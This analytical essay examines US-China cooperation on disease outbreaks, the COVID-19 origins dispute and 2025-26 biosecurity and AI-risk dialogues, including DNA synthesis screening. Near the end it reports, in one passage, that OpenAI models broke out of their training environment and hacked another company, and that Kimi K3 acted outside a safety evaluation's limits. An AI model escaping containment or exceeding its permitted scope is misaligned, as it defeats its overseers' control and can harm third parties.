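Accusations that China might use AI to make a biological weapon resemble the AIDS case more than polio or smallpox, because one country blames its potential partner for the danger they would be working on together. The polio trials are therefore a poor guide to how such accusations affect joint work. But four cases are too few to separate the effects of the conditions, and leaders mattered in all of them. Khrushchev wanted contact with the West, Johnson wanted a peaceful success, and Yeltsin needed money.

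The famous examples of cooperation are also a biased sample, because they are famous for having succeeded. Suppose that hostile governments complete 5 of every 100 joint projects that their scientists propose, while friendly ones complete 40. Historians who study only completed projects will find good examples in both groups and may conclude that hostility hardly matters, even though it prevented seven-eighths of the projects that would otherwise have been completed. Failures are harder to study because they leave few traces. The State Department rejected about 600 passport applications on political grounds in the 1950s, for example, and nobody knows what the scientists among the applicants would have done abroad. *Arbovirology and Cold War Collaborations* widens the sample a little by describing less famous research on a tick-borne encephalitis vaccine, but that research is also known because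 it produced something.

A fairer study would start with the medical visits and projects that officials planned. In 1958 the two countries signed the Lacy-Zarubin Agreement, which gave public health exchanges much of their structure, according to an essay on the history website Bunk. A historian could list the plans made under it and later agreements, find out which were carried out, and compare visits about viruses with visits about heart disease before and after accusations such as those about yellow rain.

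## Cooperation with China on outbreaks, from SARS to COVID-19

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first discussed influenza surveillance with Chinese scientists in 1978, before the two countries had full diplomatic relations. Its staff were still working in Beijing when COVID-19 began. Because the same agencies dealt with each other both when relations were good and when they were bad, their record can help show whether blame came before or after secrecy.

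### SARS and a habit of hiding outbreaks

In the autumn and winter of 2002, a new disease, later named severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), was spreading in southern China, and people there warned one another by text message to stay away from hospitals. The political scientist Deborah Seligsohn explains in *The Key Role of Multilateral Coordination in the U.S.-China Health Relationship* that officials in Guangdong province did their best to keep the news from Beijing, so the national government at first knew nothing about it.

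The WHO heard about the SARS outbreak from an unofficial source on 10 February 2003. When it asked the Chinese government, officials said the disease was under control. A WHO team that included a CDC influenza specialist arrived in China on 23 February but didn't reach Guangzhou, the provincial capital, until 4 March. A second team arrived on 23 March and had to wait for permission to go south. Permission came on 3 April, a day after the WHO issued its toughest travel warning yet. By then the larger problem was in Beijing, where a retired military doctor, Jiang Yanyong, exposed an outbreak that officials had hidden. The government admitted it on 20 April. About 40 CDC staff then joined the WHO's Beijing office, travelling on UN papers instead of American official passports, and by July the disease had stopped spreading.

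Foreign blame can't explain why officials in Guangdong hid the SARS outbreak, because nobody abroad had yet blamed China for it and the officials were hiding it from their own superiors. Seligsohn thinks the WHO's travel warnings, which threatened the Chinese economy, made Beijing pay attention. The WHO could issue them without seeming hostile to China because it warned travellers about many other countries too.

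A gentler approach had failed five years earlier. In 1997, H5N1 bird flu killed a third of the people it infected in Hong Kong, and the WHO politely asked to look for its source in southern China. Chinese officials let a team in, but the live-bird markets were closed when it arrived, and the team saw a video of a modern poultry farm instead of visiting an ordinary one. Hong Kong scientists learned far more by quietly crossing the border to collect animal samples, more than 50,000 by 2006.

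### How countries share influenza viruses

The WHO has run an influenza network since 1952. Doctors at chosen clinics and hospitals take swabs from patients with flu-like illness. A national laboratory identifies the viruses and sends a selection to one of a few WHO collaborating centres, such as the CDC's in Atlanta. Scientists there test whether antibodies from the current vaccine still recognise the new viruses. The WHO uses the results twice a year to recommend strains for the next vaccine. If viruses from a large country are missing, people everywhere may get a vaccine that is a poor match for the flu they catch the following winter.

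Samples matter even more when a bird or pig virus starts to infect people. Laboratories need the live virus to check whether existing tests, drugs and vaccine stocks work against it. They also use it to prepare a safer strain that vaccine manufacturers can grow in bulk.

Chinese scientists began sending hundreds of influenza samples a year to the CDC in Atlanta under an agreement signed in 1989. After SARS, the two countries became more ambitious. Shu, Song and colleagues (2019), in *A ten-year China-US laboratory collaboration*, report that China's surveillance network grew from 8 laboratories and 31 hospitals to 408 laboratories and 554 hospitals by 2014. It processed 38,039 specimens in 2006 and 455,180 in 2014. The Chinese government paid for most of this, including the equivalent of $46 million in 2009, while the CDC mainly supported training and quality checks. In 2010 the national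 influenza laboratory in Beijing became the sixth WHO collaborating centre, a goal that had helped Chinese scientists argue for domestic funding.

Most of the people who wrote this account worked for the two agencies, so they had reason to present the work as a success. But the response to a new bird flu, H7N9, supports their account. On 31 March 2013 the Beijing laboratory reported the first human case to the WHO, less than a week after receiving the specimen. It then shared the virus with other WHO centres and qualified laboratories worldwide. American and other foreign experts joined a mission to Beijing and Shanghai from 18 to 24 April, whereas ten years earlier foreign experts had struggled to reach the affected city. Two Chinese scientists also spent three months in Atlanta learning to sequence the virus in more detail.

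Both countries benefited from cooperating. When a new H1N1 flu spread from North America in 2009, the CDC gave China the virus's genetic sequence. Chinese scientists quickly used it to make test kits and gave kits to 13 other countries.

Cooperation on animal disease worked much less well. Seligsohn recalls that the Chinese health authorities reported human cases of H5N1 promptly in 2004 and 2005, but agricultural officials weren't catching the outbreaks in birds, so these were detected through human cases. The US government told Congress that China was uncooperative because the WHO was not getting the bird samples it needed. The division between China's health and agricultural bureaucracies explains this better than hostility to the United States does, since China was sharing human samples at the time. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that coordination with the animal health authorities remained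 limited.

### Why Indonesia refused, and why H7N9 samples stopped

In early 2007, Indonesia, which had a severe H5N1 problem, stopped sending its viruses to the WHO network. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. She objected that poor countries gave their viruses away and then could not afford the vaccines that companies made from them.

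Her complaint was logical. Suppose manufacturers can make 500 million doses in the first six months of a pandemic and rich countries have already ordered all of them. A poor country that shares its virus makes those doses possible but gets none, so it is no better off than if it had refused. Guaranteeing it a share of the doses would change that, but using friendlier language would not.

Supari suggested in a 2008 book that the United States might use the samples to make weapons, but this accusation came after the refusal, and WHO members settled the dispute by changing the terms. Under a framework they adopted in 2011, companies that use the network help pay for it and promise to provide vaccines, drugs or other help in a pandemic. The framework covers only influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, although the WHO Pandemic Agreement is meant to extend a similar bargain to other pathogens.

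China's record on sharing H7N9 also got worse. The New York Times reported in August 2018 that China had withheld samples from American laboratories for more than a year, despite repeated requests. The samples were important because the winter of 2016–17 had brought by far the largest wave of human cases. Some scientists worried that the trade dispute would disrupt such exchanges further. The dispute could have prolonged the delay but can't have started it, because the delay must have begun by the summer of 2017 and Washington did not announce its broad tariffs on Chinese goods until March 2018. Chinese laboratories may have wanted to publish first or develop their own vaccine, or officials may have been guarding the viruses as a national resource, but there is no good public evidence about which explanation is right.

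### Ebola, then fewer Americans in Beijing

US-Chinese cooperation peaked in West Africa after Ebola spread there in 2014. China had people and money to send but little experience of the disease. Its laboratory scientists had worked with Americans since 2006 through a CDC programme, and these ties allowed the two countries to train health workers together in Sierra Leone, according to *Global Disease Detection*, a review of the programme. The Fogarty International Center quoted Sylvia Burwell, then US health secretary, as saying that the partnership between American and Chinese staff in China's mobile laboratory had helped save lives.

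The two governments agreed to help set up a disease control agency for Africa, but former American officials told Seligsohn that they had begun to worry about why China wanted samples. Some thought China might use the DNA to track individuals, and others thought Chinese biotechnology companies would profit from it. She found no public evidence for either concern, and Americans had themselves been asking China for samples for decades. The Obama administration kept cooperating with China despite these private suspicions.

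Figures the CDC gave to Greenberg show that its presence in China shrank sharply in 2019 (*Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0*, 2020).

| CDC staff in China | Before the cuts | By December 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All programmes | 8 Americans, 39 Chinese | 3 Americans, 11 Chinese |
| Outbreak detection and training | 4 Americans, 10 Chinese | 0 Americans, 5 Chinese |
| HIV/AIDS | 1 American, 10 Chinese | None |

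Linda Quick, one of the Americans who left, was an epidemiologist who worked inside China's disease control agency and advised on a training programme for outbreak investigators. CDC (2022) credits trainees in that programme with more than 2,000 investigations. Quick left in July 2019, during the trade dispute, after learning that her post would end that September, according to Reuters reporting summarised in KFF's *CDC Epidemiologist Embedded With China’s Disease Control Agency Left Post In July*.

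Much of the reduction came from a loss of funding. After Ebola, Congress gave the CDC about $600 million for outbreak work abroad, and that money ran out in 2019. In January 2018 the agency told staff that it would concentrate on ten countries, not including China. The cuts affected dozens of countries, so they were not simply a punishment for China. But Seligsohn's interviews suggest that rivalry mattered too. From 2018 Washington showed little interest in what Americans in Beijing were doing, and their contacts kept more distance to avoid being harmed by the worsening relationship. The umbrella agreement on science lapsed for 18 months. In April 2018 China also began to require that data from international research pass through government centres before foreigners could use it.

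Tom Frieden, a former CDC director, thought a full American team might have noticed COVID-19 sooner, but this is hard to know. Any head start would probably have been small, because a Wuhan doctor first warned colleagues on 30 December 2019 and the WHO's Beijing office spotted a notice from the city the next day. Still, a few days can matter at the start of an epidemic, and an American who worked beside Chinese investigators would have had contacts to call for information.

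### The laboratory in Wuhan

After SARS, China wanted a laboratory of the highest safety level, known as BSL-4, where researchers wear sealed suits with their own air supply. In 2004 France agreed to help build one at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, modelled on a laboratory in Lyon. Some French security officials objected, fearing that China could use it for weapons research. The building was ready in 2015, and scientists began working there on dangerous pathogens about three years later. The two governments had expected about 50 French researchers to work there, but they never came. France had supplied the equipment and expertise that worried those officials without getting the daily contact that might have reassured them.

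American diplomats learned a little more by visiting the institute. In January 2018 they reported to Washington that its own scientists had described a serious shortage of trained technicians for the new BSL-4 laboratory. The diplomats recommended more American help, but the United States didn't provide it. Friendly contact had revealed a safety problem, which the Chinese scientists had volunteered. However, Shi Zhengli, who led the institute's work on bat coronaviruses, later said that her team did that work not in the BSL-4 laboratory but at the lower biosafety levels 2 and 3.

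The United States had also been funding some of the coronavirus research. NIH gave grants to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, which passed part of the money to the institute as subawards. The US Agency for International Development also funded work there, through the University of California, Davis, and EcoHealth. *NIH Could Take Additional Actions to Manage Risks Involving Foreign Subrecipients* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found seven subawards, worth more than $2 million in total, to three Chinese institutions, including a military medical academy, between 2014 and 2021.

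NIH oversaw this research badly while relations were still good. It required EcoHealth to report immediately if a modified virus grew much better than the original. HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) found that a progress report with relevant results arrived late and that NIH did not follow up on it until nearly two years after the due date. NIH then concluded that EcoHealth should have reported the research immediately. EcoHealth disputed that the report was late and that the virus had shown enhanced growth. The inspectors did not assess the science. The viruses in those experiments were too distantly related to SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, to have been its source.

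The Wuhan institute cooperated with EcoHealth's monitoring for several years but stopped after the outbreak, and the US government's actions may have contributed. In April 2020 NIH ended the grant under pressure from the Trump administration, and the inspectors found that this broke NIH's own rules. NIH later reinstated the grant but immediately suspended it, then ended the institute's share in August 2022 (The Intercept, 2023). When NIH asked for the institute's laboratory notebooks in late 2021, it had already stopped paying and had little to offer in return. But fear of what the notebooks contained would also explain why the institute didn't send them.

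Collaboration with the Wuhan Institute of Virology offers little support to either critics or defenders of cooperation. Years of joint work produced viruses, sequences and papers, but no outsider regularly observed safety practices in the rooms where the coronavirus work took place. NIH dealt with the institute only through an intermediary and was slow to read the reports it did receive. A partner that funds hazardous research could make payment depend on safety inspections from the start. Asking for inspections would be much harder after an accident, or after a disaster suspected to be one.

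Outsiders have learned something from ordinary scientific papers that they did not learn through official requests. In 2025, scientists at the institute published work on a bat coronavirus that can enter human cells, and stated that they had handled it at biosafety level 2 with some extra precautions. The WHO's expert group on the origins of new pathogens cited that statement when it advised countries to consider stricter rules for such viruses.

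### The sequence and the vaccines

The heads of the American and Chinese disease control agencies were speaking by phone by 3 January 2020, and on 6 January Robert Redfield, the American head, offered help. On 11 January Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, released the first complete genome of the new virus through an Australian colleague, Edward Holmes, without waiting for official permission. Chinese laboratories had probably sequenced much of it in December. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the day after the release. Credit for the release belongs mainly to the two scientists, who trusted each other, though it is often described as an act of Chinese openness.

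Vaccine developers no longer needed a virus sample to begin. NIH and Moderna settled the design of their vaccine on 13 January, using the published genetic sequence and earlier research on how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the right shape. The first volunteer received it on 16 March. The German company BioNTech also started from the published sequence. Once the sequence was public, China could not have delayed these vaccines by withholding samples, as a country could with older influenza vaccines.

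American and Chinese scientists initially wrote more together, despite the quarrel between their governments. Caroline Wagner of Ohio State University and her colleagues found that joint American and Chinese papers made up 4.9% of coronavirus research in the first months of the pandemic, up from 3.6% before it. In a later count for all of 2020, they found that China took an early lead but that its output and its part in international papers fell quickly during the year. The fall coincided with rising hostility and new Chinese controls on publication, but also with falling case numbers in China. Wagner's team found that research followed cases closely in every country, so blame is at most part of the explanation.

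### Where the dispute over origins stands

The fullest international review is the WHO expert group's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). It concluded that most of the available scientific evidence supports an animal origin, either directly from bats or through another species. The Huanan market in Wuhan clearly played a large part in the early spread, but the group could not establish that people were first infected there. It could not confirm or rule out a laboratory accident because it had not received the information it needed, and it found no scientific evidence favouring deliberate manipulation. In 2026, 23 of the group's 27 original members restated their position in Nature's *COVID’s origins*, saying that certainty was impossible without more data.

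Even this group had trouble staying independent of politics. Members from China, Russia and Cambodia asked for their names to be left off the report, and a Cuban member objected to the group considering a laboratory accident at all.

American intelligence agencies have disagreed about the origin of COVID-19. In 2023 the National Intelligence Council and four agencies thought natural exposure to an animal was the most likely origin, the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory accident, and the CIA and another agency were undecided. All of them rejected the idea that China had developed the virus as a weapon. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, with low confidence.

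The political leadership has since gone much further. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin. So does the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, a June 2026 press release accompanying newly released documents. The press release claims more than the documents appear to show, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe for*. This criticism carries some weight because the group has spent years investigating a possible laboratory leak. The press release mainly targeted an American, Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the research. The origins debate is therefore partly a domestic dispute, and it intensified again in July 2026 after the release of Fauci's pandemic diaries, according to Carlson's *Animal spillover?*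 (2026).

China's government said in an April 2025 white paper that the search in China for the virus's origin was finished and that the virus had reached the country on frozen goods from abroad. The WHO group disagreed that the search was finished and found no new evidence for the frozen-goods theory.

Much of the missing information about the origin of COVID-19 is in China. The WHO has asked for 508 genetic sequences from patients who fell ill in January and February 2020, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, and staff health records and safety audits from the city's laboratories. WHO (2025) said that China had shared none of this. But Western governments have also withheld information needed to check the case against Wuhan. The United States refused to give the WHO's expert group the data behind its intelligence assessments. German newspapers reported in 2025 that Germany's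 foreign intelligence service had privately put the probability of a laboratory accident at 80% to 95%, but the German government told the WHO that it was still preparing its report.

### Did accusations cause the secrecy?

The spiral model predicts that China's secrecy followed the accusations, while the deterrence model predicts that it came first, though hostile speeches could still have made it worse. The table compares China's conduct with American words and actions.

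| Date | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early January 2020 | Police reprimand a doctor for spreading rumours; officials restrict publication about the virus | CDC offers help |
| 11–24 January 2020 | Scientists release the genome; authorities close Zhang's laboratory; a WHO team visits Wuhan | President Trump thanks China for its "transparency" |
| March–April 2020 | An official suggests that the US Army brought the virus; Beijing tightens approval of papers on origins | Trump says "Chinese virus"; NIH ends the EcoHealth grant |
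| January–March 2021 | An international team visits Wuhan but makes no laboratory inspection | President Biden keeps the country in the WHO |
| May–July 2021 | Beijing rejects a second WHO study that would include laboratory audits | Biden orders a 90-day intelligence review |
| 2022–2023 | Chinese scientists publish blood tests and, later, market data | Agencies publish divided assessments |
| April 2025 | A white paper calls the search in China finished | The White House declares a laboratory leak |

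The first two rows are strong evidence against the idea that American accusations started the secrecy. Chinese officials were silencing doctors and controlling publication while Washington was offering help and the president was praising them. Guangdong's officials had behaved in much the same way in 2002. *Progress in public health risk communication in China* (Frost, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes how the CDC helped China improve the way it informs the public about outbreaks from 2006 to 2017. That help may have improved Chinese health officials' skills, but it couldn't remove a local official's fear of bringing bad news to a superior.

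Accusations may well have made Beijing more secretive later. It tightened its control over papers about the virus's origins in the same weeks that Beijing and Washington began to blame each other. When Beijing rejected the WHO's plan for a second study in July 2021, a senior health official objected strongly to the attention it gave to a laboratory leak. Seligsohn thinks the American intelligence review helped to derail the WHO's work, and she doubts that Washington would have let foreigners inspect one of its own laboratories. She also notes that the Chinese government punished more than 300 people over the outbreak in Hubei, the province around Wuhan, but nobody from the institute. She takes this as a sign that Beijing did not suspect the laboratory, though a government that wanted to protect the institute would also have avoided punishing its staff.

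A gentler approach did not get the records released either. In early 2021 an international team worked with Chinese scientists in Wuhan and called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". The institute gave the team verbal assurances about safety, and the team inspected nothing. This doesn't prove that a different American tone would have failed, because the team arrived after a year of accusations. But if politeness would have been enough, we would expect such a favourable finding to have produced more.

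China has withheld details about the animals as well as the laboratory records. If it were worried only about American charges against a laboratory, it would have good reason to publish everything about the animal trade, since proof of an infected raccoon dog would clear the institute. Withholding both fits better with a wish to avoid responsibility for any origin inside the country, whoever suggests it.

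China still cooperated somewhat on the search for the virus's origins after years of blame, but usually late and on terms that made the results hard for outsiders to check. Chinese scientists tested 43,850 stored samples from Wuhan blood donors, as the 2021 mission had recommended, and reported no antibodies to the virus in any of them. The mission had wanted foreign laboratories to take part in such tests. In 2023, China's disease control agency released genetic data from samples its staff had collected at the market three years earlier. The WHO group learned of the data only when foreign scientists analysed them.

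## Safeguards and talks in 2025 and 2026

The origin of COVID-19 was still disputed in November 2025, when American and Chinese experts met in Beijing to discuss biological risks. Some cooperation has continued alongside the accusations, although much of it so far has been talk.

This section distinguishes four stages: statement, commitment, implementation and measured effect. An official who says that suppliers should check orders for custom DNA has made a statement. A government that passes a law requiring the checks has made a commitment, and suppliers implement it when they start checking. Showing a measured effect takes further evidence, such as a test in which suppliers refuse a larger number of dangerous orders than they did before. An agreement can be sincere and still never get beyond a statement.

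### What American and Chinese experts agreed

The Beijing meeting was a Track II dialogue, so the participants came from universities, companies and non-governmental organisations and could not negotiate for their governments. According to NTI, it built on earlier exchanges with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), including an online round. NTI (2026) dates the resulting joint statement to February 2026. In it, NTI and CACDA call on the international community to do seven things:

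- treat the prevention of biological misuse by non-state actors as a shared priority
- take part in joint assessments of new biological risks, including those from AI
- invest in technical safeguards for AI tools used in biology
- pursue mandatory screening of DNA and RNA orders and of customers, in line with each country's laws
- support experts who write common standards for overseeing dual-use research
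- develop national and international rules against mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image molecules
- train younger specialists through exchanges and workshops

The fourth point is the most concrete, because anyone can check whether a government has made screening mandatory. The others contain no deadlines, funding amounts or other figures, so a government could claim that it already follows most of them.

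The seven points do not cover state weapons programmes, the Biological Weapons Convention, the reporting of laboratory accidents or the origin of COVID-19. The two organisations concentrated on terrorists and other non-state actors, a danger that both countries fear and that neither has to blame on the other. Critics of blame can fairly point out how much the experts agreed on once they left the rivalry aside. Defenders can fairly reply that the experts left out the danger that worries Andrew Weber most, and that screening for terrorists would not reveal a government's secret programme.

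Jaime Yassif, then an NTI vice president, and Dai Huaicheng, CACDA's secretary general, signed the text as co-chairs of the dialogue. Neither could commit a government, but a Chinese arms control association would be unlikely to endorse mandatory screening if Beijing strongly opposed it, so Dai's signature is weak evidence that Chinese officials would tolerate it. Yassif's signature is much weaker evidence of the US government's views, because American nonprofits often recommend policies that the administration rejects.

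The dialogue is one of several. R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in a separate Track II dialogue on AI and national security, discusses the two countries' shared concern about AI-enabled biological risks in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). NTI has also launched an international working group with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, to improve tests of what AI models can do in biology. This work is much more sensitive than running workshops for young specialists. If the group shares real test methods, it will go further than anything the governments have announced.

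Unofficial work may have grown while official relations were poor. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay honoured in a student contest, joint research on AI governance intensified while policy cooperation broke down. One product is a shared glossary of AI terms by experts at Brookings and Tsinghua University. But a glossary gives no one access to a pathogen or an AI model, so its survival does not show that joint laboratory work would also survive poor relations.

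### Mirror life and the Tianjin guidelines

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect such a bacterium. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not detect it either.

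In December 2024, 38 scientists, including several in the United States and China, described this danger in the journal *Science* and argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerges that they would be safe. Some of the scientists had previously worked towards building mirror cells. NTI and CACDA go a little further and reaffirm "the shared view that such organisms should never be created".

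This was probably an easy subject to agree on. Nobody could yet build a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade, so no company had to give up a product. No state could expect its own people, crops or livestock to be immune. The position shows that American and Chinese scientists can take a danger seriously together, but it is weak evidence of what they would do if one country already had the organism and thought it useful. No treaty backs the position.

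The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines cover more ordinary laboratory practice. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a worldwide network of science academies, led the work. The guidelines set out ten principles for scientists and institutions, including managing research risks, training staff and taking care over what to publish. American and Chinese specialists finished this common text in 2021, one of the worst years of the dispute over COVID-19's origins.

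The InterAcademy Partnership endorsed the guidelines that year, and the WHO mentioned them in its 2022 guidance on responsible research. China also wanted the members of the Biological Weapons Convention to endorse them at the 2022 review conference, but they did not. Endorsement by academies is a better sign of adoption than a signature by the people who wrote the text. However, it doesn't show how many laboratories changed their training or publication rules to follow the ten principles, and nobody is responsible for checking.

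### How suppliers check orders for DNA

Synthesis screening has got much further in practice. To order custom DNA, a biologist sends the sequence to a supplier, whose software compares it with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. A match may be innocent, because dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives and many scientists have good reasons to study the dangerous ones. The supplier therefore also checks who the customer is and whether the order makes sense for their work. It then fills the order, holds it for further questions, or refuses it.

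ChinaTalk considers the customer check the hardest part. Suppose, for example, that suppliers receive 100,000 orders, ten of them from people who plan harm. The software flags nine of those ten, along with 2% of the harmless orders, or about 2,000. The customer check then has to find the roughly one in 220 flagged orders that is dangerous.

The example also helps explain why countries hesitate to share flagged orders. A list of these orders would consist mostly of honest scientists and their unpublished projects, so companies would be reluctant to give it to a foreign government, even a friendly one. ChinaTalk suggests that at first each country should deal privately with its own suspicious customers.

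Firms with roughly 80% of the world's synthesis capacity already screen orders voluntarily, according to ChinaTalk, but the share of suppliers that screen could be much lower. For example, if five large companies made 80% of the world's custom DNA and screened every order, while 45 small ones made the rest and screened nothing, a buyer trying to avoid screening could choose from 90% of the companies.

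Some of the companies that screen gene synthesis orders are Chinese. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to check both sequences and customers, admitted BGI Bio-Solutions in 2017, and GenScript is also a member. The early draft of the Biosecure Act named BGI's parent group among five companies, but American accusations evidently did not drive the Chinese firms out, since ChinaTalk still counted them among the participants in 2026. They may have stayed partly for business reasons, because foreign customers and partners expect screening, so their participation is better evidence of how companies respond to accusations than of how Beijing does.

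Chinese experts and companies have also worked with IBBIS, a Swiss-based nonprofit that offers suppliers a common tool for checking sequences. If both governments required a tool like this, they would have a shared technical starting point without exchanging customers' names. They would still need to choose what to report. The share of suppliers that have passed an outside inspection is easy to count, but a large number of tiny companies can distort it. The share of orders screened is more accurate, but private companies don't like to disclose it.

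Some evidence shows that screening software can improve. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of known toxins had got past several screening programs. After the developers updated their software, it caught about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work. This result covers only one step, and nobody has published a figure for how often suppliers as a whole stop a dangerous customer.

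Screening has other gaps. The consortium relies on its members' dues and cannot audit or punish anyone outside it. Laboratories can also buy small benchtop machines that make DNA. ChinaTalk considers these machines limited for now, and expects screening to close one of the easier routes to a pathogen, but not all of them.

Neither government has made the checks compulsory. In May 2025 President Trump gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the previous American screening framework, but they had not produced a new one when ChinaTalk discussed the subject more than a year later. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined a call for mandatory screening. Congress is considering two bills. The Senate bill, from Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would require screening, create a federal list of dangerous sequences, set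 up a testing programme at NIST and have the White House science office review gaps in biosecurity oversight. The House bill, which August Pfluger and Chrissy Houlahan introduced in August, includes only the screening requirement and the list.

In China, Article 63 of the Biosecurity Law requires government departments and military bodies to monitor the making, import and transfer of organisms, toxins and equipment that terrorists or weapons makers could use. Officials could plausibly read this as a basis for screening, but the article does not specify what a DNA supplier should check.

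Two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, support the Senate bill, so resistance from large suppliers cannot explain the American delay. Both companies already pay for screening, and a law would mostly add costs for competitors who undercut them by skipping it. The cost of screening also looks modest compared with that of a pandemic. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, estimated that each £1 spent on screening in the UK would avert £3.50 in losses, although any such figure depends on a guess about how likely an attack is. The United States could pass a screening law without China's consent, so its failure to do so is a domestic one.

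### The AI dialogue

The United States and China last held official talks on AI risks in May 2024, under President Biden. They agreed later that year that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, and then let the talks lapse. President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 raised the prospect of restarting them. The table compares how the two sides described each step that followed the visit.

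| 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May, Beijing | A protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting powerful models | A dialogue between the governments on AI |
| 20 September, New York | A proposed system for reporting AI incidents | Talks on issues "relating to AI" |
| 23–25 September, Washington | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | The same two items |
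| November, Shenzhen | Humans should take part in any military decision that uses AI | AI should stay under human control |

None of these public accounts mentions biology, though the May protocol comes closest. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the protocol as a set of best practices for keeping powerful models away from bad actors outside government. Those actors could easily include terrorists who want help with a pathogen. But Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) gives no scope, and officials have not since said that the protocol covers biological misuse. They may have discussed such misuse in private.

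Experts in both the United States and China had openly called for cooperation on AI-related biological risks. Before the May summit, a commentary in Tech Policy Press urged the US administration to seek common ground with China on keeping AI from helping people acquire biological or chemical weapons. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University named biosecurity among the risks that cross borders. She thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and preferred narrow work, such as technical exchanges on testing models and a way to communicate about incidents. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggested DNA screening as a possible first agreement.

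Officials seem to have been thinking mainly about hacking. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026), the United States wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. The article appeared on 7 September, three days before Anthropic published its five biological cases, so those cases can't explain why hacking was Washington's priority.

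Recent events better explain why the talks did not put biology first. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) recounts that in July a group of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked another company. Testers also found the Chinese model Kimi K3 acting outside the limits of a safety evaluation. Both countries had therefore had a frightening incident of the same kind, which they could discuss without accusing each other. No AI-assisted biological attack had given them a similar reason to prioritize biology. The choice of negotiators may also have mattered, since neither of the American leads, Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, runs an agency that deals with outbreaks or laboratories.

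The September talks also went ahead despite harsh words. On 14 September the Chinese foreign ministry accused its critics of "fearmongering". Two days later, in *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), Bessent said that Washington was open to discussing how to avoid "shared risks" and that he expected the talks to cover both open and closed models. He met Vice Premier He Lifeng on 20 September. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reported that Bessent then announced a proposal for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents that could affect national security. The governments had planned these meetings in advance, so the fact that they took place shows only that a week of quarrelling wasn't enough to stop them.

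Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) devotes one of its eight items to AI, with two sentences on the dialogue and one on the incident channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found that the White House's fact sheet matched Xinhua's account of both but did not make clear which incidents would justify using the channel. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), no public statement had explained by 17 November who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

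These details would matter in a biological emergency. Suppose an American company discovers that one of its models has helped someone in China plan work on a dangerous virus. The US government might want to warn China at once, or it might say nothing because it suspects that the person works for the Chinese state. A Chinese official who received a warning would have to decide whether it was meant as help or as an accusation. The two governments could agree in advance on what a warning contains and who receives it, so that sending one does not imply blame, but nothing they have published shows that they have done so.

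Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Christine Wormuth had asked for something similar in the spring, but her request included biology. After the summit, Bessent instead emphasised that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), he described the agreement in an interview with CNBC, and neither side has explained how it will work.

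In the same interview, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that America's best defence was to keep its lead. The Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips that Monday. The US government evidently considers it consistent to accuse China, restrict its access to chips and negotiate with it in the same week. Former American officials who spoke to Chow (2026) for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* gave a reason for the talks that does not depend on trust: they give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

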